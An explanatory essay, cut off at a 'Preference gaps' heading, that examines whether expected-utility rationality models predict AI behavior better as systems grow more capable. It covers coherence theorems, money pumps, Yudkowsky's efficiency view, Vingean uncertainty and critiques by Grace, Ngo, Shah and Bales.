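# Do idealized rationality models predict AI behavior better as capability grows?

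## What an idealized rationality model says, and how to test its predictions

An idealized rationality model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that the agent reasons without error. The agent assigns consistent probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them correctly when evidence arrives, and takes the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Decision theorists and economists use the model for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes three: as a theory of how people should decide, as a theory of how they do decide, and as a purely predictive tool, which has to get people's choices right but not their psychology. The model has a poor record of predicting people's choices.

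In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Steve Omohundro claimed that classical economic theory would describe AI systems much better than it describes humans.

Omohundro proposed predicting that a system will take the action that most increases its expected utility. To use this method, we need to know roughly what the system is trying to do, such as win at chess or run a warehouse as cheaply as it can. The dispute is over whether the method predicts behavior better as systems become more capable.

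### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Take a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails. If dollars were utilities, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Declining is worth 0, so the agent bets. In general, for an action A with possible outcomes o:

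EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Money is usually not the same as utility, though. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of winning 20,000, and a pauper may sensibly refuse, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much a forecaster needs to know to predict a choice. A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, then to stay dry but carry an umbrella, and least like to get wet. The two sets of utilities below both fit that ranking.

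| Utilities | Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First set | Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second set | Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second set | Leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

With the first set she takes the umbrella, and with the second she leaves it at home. The two sets differ only in the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. Under the first set she takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and under the second only when it is above two thirds, so a 60% chance leads to different choices. Knowing "roughly what it wants" often means knowing only how an agent ranks outcomes, so a forecaster may be unable to predict what even a perfectly rational agent will do.

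The other half of the model is learning. Bayes' rule gives the credence an agent should have in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the walker sees a clear sky, and clear mornings come before 20% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Her credence in rain falls from 0.6 to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%. Now she leaves the umbrella under either set of utilities. The forecaster who knows only her ranking still doesn't know her exact utilities, but can predict her choice if either of these two sets is right. The ideal model's forecasts are more robust when one action wins by a wide margin than when the options are close.

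### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard explanation of why an agent's choices should follow the formula. They showed that this happens whenever the agent's preferences among prospects meet four conditions, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A to B, and prefers B to some gamble between them with a high enough chance of C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B keeps that preference when both are mixed in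 the same proportion with a third prospect, so that it prefers a 30% chance of A and otherwise C to a 30% chance of B and otherwise C.

An agent whose preferences obey all four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In this literature, "coherence" means that an agent's preferences obey these axioms and its beliefs obey the axioms of probability, not that it writes fluent text.

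Behavior is "as-if" rational when it fits a rational model, whatever process produces it. The Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls between those figures. An observer can treat him as pricing a life at $510,000, or equally at $590,000, though he may never have let himself think of a figure.

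An agent that breaks the axioms can end up worse off, and the usual example is a traveler with circular preferences. Omohundro set the example in cities around San Francisco Bay, and Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), priced each leg at $50. The traveler prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, each by more than the taxi fare. Starting in San Francisco, she pays $50 to ride to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She prefers each ride to staying put, but she ends up where she started with $150 less.

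Philosophers call this a money pump, and they call an agent exploitable if some series of trades, each acceptable to it, leaves it with a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a version in which the agent swaps A for C and C for B at no charge, then pays a small sum to get A back.

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent gives 60% credence to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. It will then pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

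*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from money-pump arguments for obeying its axioms. The theorem is pure mathematics about what follows from the axioms, while the arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. Mathematics alone also cannot settle whether the threat of losses from money pumps will make AI systems obey the axioms.

### Why any behavior maximizes something

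*Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that a taxi rider can sensibly keep paying to travel in a circle forever. If she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, where she wants to be depends on the day.

Any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. Suppose a trader starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. His preferences are intransitive if they are fixed, but he maximizes his utility at every step if his utilities change over time so that he always values the new item more than the old one plus a penny. More generally, we can assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else, which makes every agent, and even a rock, a perfect maximizer. This is the triviality objection to expected-utility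 models.

Ngo considers two ways to block the trick by limiting what can count as an outcome. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, no set of observed choices can be incoherent, because the agent may prefer histories that contain those choices. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the taxi loop looks incoherent, but so do some goals that people really have. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to determine whether she succeeded. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. Ngo has since added a note that he is no longer confident these two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad point.

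Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that behavior isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalize it, because coherence constrains behavior together with the agent's internal preferences. That seems right about what coherence is, but it helps a forecaster only if they can learn those preferences from something other than the behavior.

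A forecaster can't predict what a system will do just from the claim that it maximizes expected utility. The forecaster also has to constrain the system's utilities in advance. For example, if a program is assumed to get utility only from winning chess games, the forecaster can rule out a great many moves.

The other remedy is held-out prediction, in which a researcher fits the model to some of an agent's choices and tests it on the rest. For example, she might fit utilities to 80 of 100 recorded choices and test them on the remaining 20. If the utilities can change at every moment, they will fit the 80 perfectly but be useless for predicting the 20, because a banana's value today need not have any relation to its value tomorrow. Fixed utilities will miss some of the 80 but may still predict most of the 20.

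Even then, a good score has to be compared with a competing rule's score. Predicting 18 of 20 choices correctly is unimpressive if the rule "it picks whichever option comes first" also gets 18 right. The same test applies to utilities fitted to a language model's answers.

Researchers can often restart an AI system before each choice, which they can't do with a person, so it has no memory of earlier choices. If the system still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a utility function can fit those choices only if the value it gives an outcome depends on which alternatives were offered. A function that flexible will predict new choices poorly.

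### Rivals, and what "predicts better" can mean

The most natural rival model assumes that an agent pursues goals but does so imperfectly. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with behavior that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. One of his suggestions was an agent that searches until it finds an option that is good enough and then stops. This work grew into the field of bounded rationality, a name that now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Machines are bounded too, and Arbital concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. If one chess program has a second per move and another has an hour,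 the ideal model predicts the same flawless play from both, whereas a bounded model can predict where the program with less time will go wrong.

The claim that the ideal model "predicts better" as capability grows can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The claim may be about outcomes or about individual actions. If a chess program is far stronger than its opponent, "it will win" is an excellent forecast, and it becomes more reliable as the program improves. Predicting the program's next move can get harder as it improves, because anyone who could reliably name the best move would play as well as the program does. The same difficulty arises when an AI system pursues a known goal by unfamiliar means, and for some purposes, such as watching for a dangerous step, an overseer needs to foresee those means.

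The claim may also mean that the ideal model overtakes its rivals in accuracy. In an invented example, the ideal model correctly predicts 40% of a weak system's actions and 60% of a strong system's, while a model with human-like errors built in goes from 55% to 75%. The ideal model has improved a good deal, but the model with errors is still the better one to use. "Capability" also needs a careful definition, since researchers usually vary an AI system's size, training compute or length of reasoning, and none of these is quite the same as capability.

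Researchers disagree about what will happen as capability grows. On the efficiency view, sketched on Arbital, a powerful system may well be incoherent somewhere, but humans won't be able to see where, so they can treat it as coherent. Omohundro and AI Impacts argue that incoherence wastes resources, so the system and its designers have a reason to remove it, and any selection process will tend to favor systems without it. Ngo would stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and ask, more loosely, how goal-directed a system is. Others expect strong systems to stay inconsistent in ways that no human can exploit but that still make forecasts wrong. The hot mess theory, discussed in Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, holds that more intelligent things behave less coherently. Some researchers look instead to human psychology, because a system trained on human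 writing may pick up human biases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats beliefs and goals as a forecasting tool. The forecaster ascribes to the system the beliefs and goals it ought to have, assumes it acts on them rationally, and keeps doing so for as long as the forecasts come true.

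## The efficiency view: a strong agent makes no error you can foresee

The idea that humans can treat a powerful system as coherent, even if it isn't, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claims that people will lose the ability to predict a powerful AI's errors, even if it still makes some, and that they should then expect it to do whatever best serves its goals.

### Efficiency is relative to an observer

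In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines two kinds of efficiency, each relative to a particular observer and domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

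His example of epistemic efficiency is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence won't know the exact number, and its estimate may be well off. But suppose an astronomer expects the estimate to be 10% too high. The superintelligence could follow the same reasoning that led the astronomer to expect this, and take off the 10% itself. If T is the true number and A is the agent's estimate, efficiency requires that

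E(T − A given what the observer knows) = 0

The error T − A can still be large, as long as the observer expects it to average out to zero. Efficiency is therefore a much weaker condition than accuracy, because an agent that knows little can be efficient relative to an observer who knows even less.

Yudkowsky compares this to share prices in heavily traded markets. Prices are sometimes badly wrong and then correct sharply, but someone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly moves in S&P 500 stocks from public information is almost certainly mistaken. If an investor makes steady money from a simple option-selling strategy, we suspect that one bad month will eventually wipe out the gains. Yudkowsky thinks we should be at least as skeptical of a human who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

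The comparison with markets has limits, some of which Yudkowsky points out. Traders who spot a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, and their trades move the price. Where nobody can profit from fixing a mistake, it can last for years, which is why he doesn't regard corporations as efficient. A single AI system has no traders to correct it, so it would need some other way of removing its errors. Markets also set prices rather than choose plans. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get back a reactor design at least as good as any a human could propose, so markets are a precedent only for epistemic efficiency.

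Yudkowsky illustrates instrumental efficiency with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose we expect strategy X to yield 1,000 paperclips and strategy Y to yield 1,500. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't predict that the AI will choose X. If it does, either Y had a flaw we missed or X is better than we thought. We shouldn't confidently predict Y either, because the AI may have found something better than both.

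The rule helps us reject bad forecasts. For example, someone might argue that the AI would keep a factory's workers because it needs people to run the machines. If we can see a way for it to run the machines with fewer resources, the argument fails, even though we still don't know what the AI would do. A separate Arbital entry takes all the psychology out of the ideal model by suggesting that we picture the paperclip maximizer as a time machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips.

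Both kinds of efficiency require breadth as well as skill. The agent must be able to consider any useful hypothesis or strategy that the observer can. A chess program can't consider bribing its opponent, so however well it plays, it isn't efficient relative to a human at the broader task of getting people to lose to it.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalling his attempt to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write that story. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have foreseen all its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did by copying them, but they knew it would try to win.

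Even when we can't predict a player's moves, believing that the player is good helps us predict who will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a hypothetical game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur trying to predict either player's next move can only pick the one that looks best to the amateur, so the guess is the same for both players. The belief that Kasparov is better changes only the forecast of who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive.

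We can put numbers on this with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead (d) | Expected score | Points dropped per 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
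| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws, so it isn't necessarily a 91% chance of winning. Either way, the result gets easier to predict as the lead grows. The formula doesn't predict the moves. White has 20 legal first moves, and a novice who assigns 5% to each will be perfectly calibrated but know almost nothing about what the program will play.

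Stronger chess play is not necessarily harder to predict, although Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says we become less sure of a chess program's next move as we become more sure that it will win. A beginner's moves are also hard to predict, because there are so many ways to play badly, and a master may find them harder to guess than another master's. The argument about copying Deep Blue shows only that a weaker player can't predict all of its moves. A club player might guess 30 of its 40 moves in a game, including every obvious recapture, and lose because of the other ten.

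Yampolskiy (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He accepts that people might still predict its actions better than chance, which is all that a held-out test of the ideal model requires.

A commenter on Vinge's Principle objects that we could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in theory, but Vinge's Principle concerns prediction without a machine, and nobody could finish the calculations in time. More practically, researchers who have a copy of an AI system can run it and see what it does. That may predict the system's actions very well, but it doesn't require assuming that the system is rational.

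Yudkowsky's example of RandomBlue relies more on the assumption of rationality. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, posted in October 2008, he had described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player, shows how this differs from ordinary randomness. It picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The human's forecast for any given turn is therefore the same against RandomBlue as against Deep Blue, but the human should expect to do much better against RandomBlue.

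The human should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which player makes it. Suppose the human thinks the obvious move would give Deep Blue a 60% chance of winning and a strange-looking alternative only 30%, and so assigns the strange move a probability of 2%. If Deep Blue plays it anyway, Deep Blue must have rated it above every other move, so the human should conclude that it is probably much better than it looked. If RandomBlue plays the same move, a 2% chance happened to come up, and the human has no reason to revise the 30% estimate.

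This inference needs independent evidence that the player is strong, since the same move from a beginner would probably be a blunder.

Some commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that predicting an outcome without the steps was special. One pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate but the ball always ends up in the hole. Another replied that we could work out where the ball would end up if we knew the probability of each bounce, but that to predict Kasparov's result we would need to know that he was trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his moves.

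A third commenter's example, a thermostat, is harder to dismiss. If we set it to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat reliably steers toward a target without anything like consistent probabilities or a utility function over gambles. Elo forecasts don't require those things either, since they are based on the results of past games. So correctly predicting that a strong system will succeed is only weak evidence for the ideal model over the simpler rule that the system usually gets what it aims at. Better evidence would come from situations where the system has no track record and the model and the rule give different forecasts.

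### What an outcome forecast needs

The visitor in the car can predict that he will arrive at the airport because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city. More generally, to forecast an outcome we need to know the agent's goal and its options, and the agent has to be capable enough in that domain to overcome the obstacles it faces.

Chess players' goals are easy to know because the rules define winning. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases, people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Some forecasts are still possible. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected that a superintelligence would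 colonize space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that economic rationality would make some of the behavior of competing superintelligences predictable. These forecasts rely on steps that would be useful for a wide range of goals, and they are less reliable if the goal is unusual.

The second requirement is easy to overlook because in a board game the rules also fix the options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. An AI system with internet access has many more options, and nobody has listed them. We might correctly predict that it will reach its goal and still be wrong about what else it will do along the way. In games like tic-tac-toe, by contrast, people already know how to play perfectly, so no program can outplay them, and an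 observer can foresee the moves as well as the result.

The third requirement limits how much growing capability helps a forecaster. The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two ratings. If two evenly matched programs both gain 1,000 points, each still has an expected score of 0.5, and the winner is as hard to predict as before. Greater capability makes success easier to predict when the opponent or task stays the same, but not when AI systems compete with others that are improving just as fast. A lead in one domain also may not carry over to another, so we can't infer from an 800-point lead at chess how well a program would negotiate.

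### The self-correction proof

Why should we expect AI systems to become efficient at all? A commenter on Arbital offers a short proof with two premises:

1. An AI won't knowingly be biased, because if it knew that it had a bias it would correct it.
2. A superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose a superintelligence makes an error that humans can predict. By the second premise, the superintelligence can predict the error too. By the first, it would already have corrected the error. So the superintelligence can't make any such error, and it is efficient at every task.

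The second premise is ambiguous. Suppose a system has 100 biases, of which it can find 95 and humans can find 60. The system is much better than humans at finding its own biases, but if humans can find even one of the five it misses, they can predict an error that it doesn't correct. The proof works only if the system can find every bias that any human can find. We could define a superintelligence as a system that can do this, but then the premise would assume most of what the proof was supposed to show, and we would still need to find out whether any real system met the definition.

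Humans may also have evidence that the system lacks. Suppose researchers ask an AI system how long each of 1,000 software projects will take, restarting it each time so that it doesn't remember its earlier estimates, and find that the estimates are 20% too low on average. They can now predict the direction of its next error. The system may be unable to discover the bias by thinking alone, but it can adjust if the researchers tell it about the 20%. Yudkowsky's argument about the star assumes that the superintelligence can reproduce the astronomer's thinking, which is plausible, but thinking can't always replace data. People with inside information can beat an otherwise efficient market for the same reason.

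The first premise is harder to defend for errors that take a lot of computation to correct. If an agent learns that its estimates are 10% too high, it can divide them by 1.1 with almost no computation. But a chess program with one second per move can't correct its mistakes so easily, even if its designers have told it that a longer search would find better moves. A person with an hour to study the position might foresee one of those mistakes. The program may be making the best possible use of its second, and an ideal agent that took thinking time into account would leave some errors uncorrected too, but the program still isn't efficient relative to that person.

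The premise also assumes that the part of the system that detects a bias can change the part that makes the estimates. People often know that they underestimate how long things take and are still late.

Finally, the proof is about predictions, so it needs another step to establish instrumental efficiency. An agent could judge every plan it considers without bias and still never think of the plan a human would have suggested. The proof is most convincing for simple numerical biases that anyone could detect from public information, and it gives much less reason to expect efficiency when errors are hard to detect or fix.

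### Does it matter whether an agent is fully efficient?

Yudkowsky acknowledges in the same Arbital entry that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains, such as tic-tac-toe. He thought a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move than a chess program far stronger than any human, so a move that looked like a mistake might really be one. An ordinary player, however, should treat the same program as efficient. He wrote this in the 2010s, and chess programs have improved since. But humans have also learned to beat superhuman Go programs, so being much stronger than humans doesn't guarantee efficiency.

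A commenter argued that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter than humans in every way. The commenter thought efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people care about, but that almost none of them require it. A respondent defended the concept as a plausible result of enough cognitive power and a quick answer to people who expect a very capable AI to overlook something obvious. The respondent also conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

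Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to use any tactic that a human can think of, or to anticipate any tactic that a human has thought of. A commenter there adds that Yudkowsky often says the hard safety problems arise in systems that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially about human behavior. The commenter also accuses him of switching between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

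A forecaster can safely rule out X because Y looks better only if the agent is efficient in that domain. A very capable agent that isn't efficient there might still choose X because it never thought of Y or misjudged it. So if the systems that matter most are uneven, an AI can be powerful enough to be dangerous or valuable well before the efficiency view gives reliable forecasts of what it will do.

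A group of people can test whether a system is efficient relative to them, one domain at a time. Before seeing each of 100 estimates from the system, forecasters could write down whether they expect it to be too high or too low. If the system is efficient and its errors are equally likely to fall on either side, the forecasters should be right about 50 times, and a score of 70 would be strong evidence that the system isn't efficient. For strategies, they could propose alternatives to the system's plans and compare the two in a simulation. If they never find an improvement, the system may be efficient relative to them, but people with more time, better tools or access to its past mistakes might still predict its errors.

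## Whether pressure to avoid losses produces expected-utility maximizers

The self-correction proof assumes that an AI would fix any bias it knew about. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that we should expect this, at least for incoherence, because an incoherent agent loses things it values.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was that an agent is vulnerable to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

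Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, has three steps:

1. In some situations, an incoherent agent will do something plainly worse than an alternative it had, such as paying for taxis in a circle.
2. Strong and general optimization removes behavior that is plainly worse than an alternative, if the alternative is cheap to compute.
3. Once it has removed all the incoherence that humans could have foreseen, the agent will look coherent to humans.

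Yudkowsky points out the further assumption that if we can't predict any particular incoherence, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

### Paying a cent to flip a switch and a cent to flip it back

The taxi rider's preferences look odd from the start, but Yudkowsky's other example uses preferences that most people share. It is a simplified version of a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais.

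| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 10% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 9% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people pick A in Choice 1 and B in Choice 2. Either pick is sensible by itself, but no utility function allows both. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $1 million a utility of u, and winning $5 million a utility of v. Picking A in Choice 1 means u > 0.9v. Picking B in Choice 2 means 0.09v > 0.1u, so 0.9v > u. The two picks violate independence because Choice 2 is a 10% chance of facing Choice 1.

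Suppose someone with these preferences is about to play Choice 2, and a switch determines which option she gets. The switch is set to A, so she pays a cent to move it to B. The organizer rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows anything but a 9, she wins nothing wherever the switch is. If it shows a 9, she now faces Choice 1, where she prefers the certain million, so she pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

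However the die lands, she ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone. Nine times out of ten she has paid one cent for nothing, and the tenth time she has paid two cents for a prize she would have won anyway.

But a player who foresees this can keep her money. She knows she would flip the switch back after a 9, so the first cent would buy her nothing and she doesn't pay it. Gustafsson therefore holds money-pump arguments to a stricter standard. They must show that the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face.

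The player could therefore stop losing cents either by changing her preferences to fit a utility function or by keeping them and planning around them. We'd expect more capable systems to be better at planning ahead, so they may avoid the loss without becoming coherent. A player who plans ahead would still pick A in Choice 1 and B in Choice 2 if she were offered each choice separately, with no switch, so any utility function we fitted to her would mispredict one of them.

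### How losses could change an agent

The argument applies even to an AI that knows no decision theory. Yudkowsky thinks it is enough for the agent or its programmers to notice that it is wasting money. In her post for AI Impacts, Grace describes three ways such losses could make agents more coherent. An agent may revise its own conflicting preferences. Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may favor more coherent versions. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones, as some economists have argued that well-run firms do.

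Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, when $5 would have bought access all day. An observer could rationalize these purchases. But if the program's actual goal is for the user to have both a good membership and money, and it just weighs them differently each time, then the program, its makers and its user all have a reason to change it.

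Suppose an agent will trade a red ball for anything between 10 and 15 blue balls, in either direction. A trader can buy a red ball from it for 10 blue balls and sell it back for 15. Grace expects that if the agent changes to avoid such losses, it will settle on a price like 12. She thinks it very unlikely to develop a strange new desire that makes its old trades rational. If she is right, forecasters can learn something about a coherent agent's utilities from its less coherent predecessors.

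Katja Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which is hard if the conflict involves many preferences at once. It must face a large enough realistic chance of loss to make the problem a priority. It must respond by becoming more coherent, rather than by concluding that the losses are fine because each trade was an improvement. And it must be able to alter its own preferences.

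Humans often fail these conditions, and still choose incoherently in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. *AI prediction case study 5* treats humans as a possible counterexample to Omohundro's claim about drives, since an AI could have any motivation that a human has. Financial traders probably come closest to maximizing expected utility, and only at work. Human behavior is weaker evidence about software, because people can edit and test software far more easily than a brain.

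Selection by designers doesn't depend on the agent's ability to edit itself, but it can miss losses that are spread across tasks. Suppose developers train a system on separate tasks and score each one separately. If the system would pay to swap A for B in one task, B for C in another, and C for A in a third, no single score reflects the total loss, so training doesn't select against the cycle.

### Does avoiding exploitation require all four axioms?

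In a paper that Harris summarizes, the philosopher Adam Bales splits the argument into three premises, which he calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness, and rejects all three.

Exploitability is the premise that an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to trades that guarantee a loss. Bales finds no such trades for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than take any risk of C to get A. It would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same to remove a risk of one in a trillion. The agent gets a little more safety each time, so these trades don't guarantee a loss, though paying that much may seem excessive. Bales calls this quasi-exploitability and doubts that AI systems will necessarily avoid it. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might consider the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad, and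 pay a fixed price for any reduction in its probability.

Defenders of the argument can probably accept this gap. Bales himself suggests that we could assume continuity just to keep the model simple. But the assumption would mislead us about a system with an absolute prohibition, which no benefit could outweigh, so we need to check it whenever designers have tried to build in such a prohibition.

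### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Avoidance is the premise that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and exploitability seems to interfere with competence. Bales accepts that this work will make the systems less exploitable but doubts that it will make them immune to exploitation.

Immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems. An agent loses nothing from trades that nobody offers it. To exploit its preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone would have to know about them, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral to sell. An agent that obeys every axiom can still lose money to a fraudster or a better-informed investor, so an adversary who can't use a money pump may find another method.

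Making an AI system's preferences consistent also takes work that developers could instead put into, say, teaching it about finance, which might protect it better from losses. Maximizing expected utility also becomes computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes between enough possible states of the world.

Limited computation can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a theorem and a lemma that helps prove it. An agent might say the theorem is 30% likely to be true. When asked later how likely the theorem and lemma are to both be true, it might see how the proof could go and say 50%, even though two claims can't be more likely together than either is alone. The agent may never have held both beliefs at once, but someone watching it answer would see the inconsistency.

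Bales's third disadvantage arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these, so it might prefer A to C and pay to trade C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome. This gives an incoherent AI a reason to leave its successor incoherent. That reason doesn't apply when people with different preferences design the successor, and even the original AI might accept such trades to avoid larger losses.

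Bales also argues that some successful institutions are exploitable. For example, a three-member company board might be choosing a city for a new office. Alice's order of preference is Chicago, Austin, Boston. Bob's is Austin, Boston, Chicago, and Carol's is Boston, Chicago, Austin. By two votes to one, the board prefers Austin to Boston, Boston to Chicago, and Chicago to Austin. Every member has transitive preferences, but if someone kept offering the board swaps for a small fee, it would keep paying to cycle through the same three cities.

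Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. This is good evidence that an organization can survive with a procedure that sometimes produces cycles. It is weaker evidence that organizations survive money pumps, because a board can refuse to reopen a decision and few outsiders can set its agenda. Boards may keep majority voting because it has other advantages and the cycles do them almost no harm.

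### Would the conclusion help a forecaster?

Informativeness is the premise that knowing an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility would let us make useful predictions. The triviality objection defeats this premise unless we can constrain which utility functions the AI might have. Bales suggests basing the constraints on how developers train AI systems, or assuming that utility functions will be fairly simple. But Harris wonders whether all the predictions would then come from those assumptions, with expected-utility theory adding nothing.

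The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had earlier used the triviality objection to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness, since even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes some utility function. Grace replies that coherence can be informative without ruling out any behavior, because it can make some behaviors more likely than others. AI systems probably start out caring about things like money or clicks, and she expects more consistent versions to care about the same things. In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Shah says people who argue for AI risk need a separate argument that AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks plausible ones exist.

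Ngo broadly agrees with Shah. The axioms are about preferences among hypothetical options at a single time, but Yudkowsky's conclusion is about a series of real choices under uncertainty. Ngo says that if we count only those differences between outcomes that humans consider important, the theorems no longer support the conclusion.

One possible repair is to treat two histories of the world as the same outcome unless some optimization process would favor one over the other. Nobody trains an AI to twitch in one exact sequence rather than another, so under this rule we couldn't explain its twitching as the pursuit of that sequence. This gives Yudkowsky's conclusion some content, but it requires a forecaster to know what the relevant people and training processes favor, which can't be derived from the theorems.

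### Preference gaps

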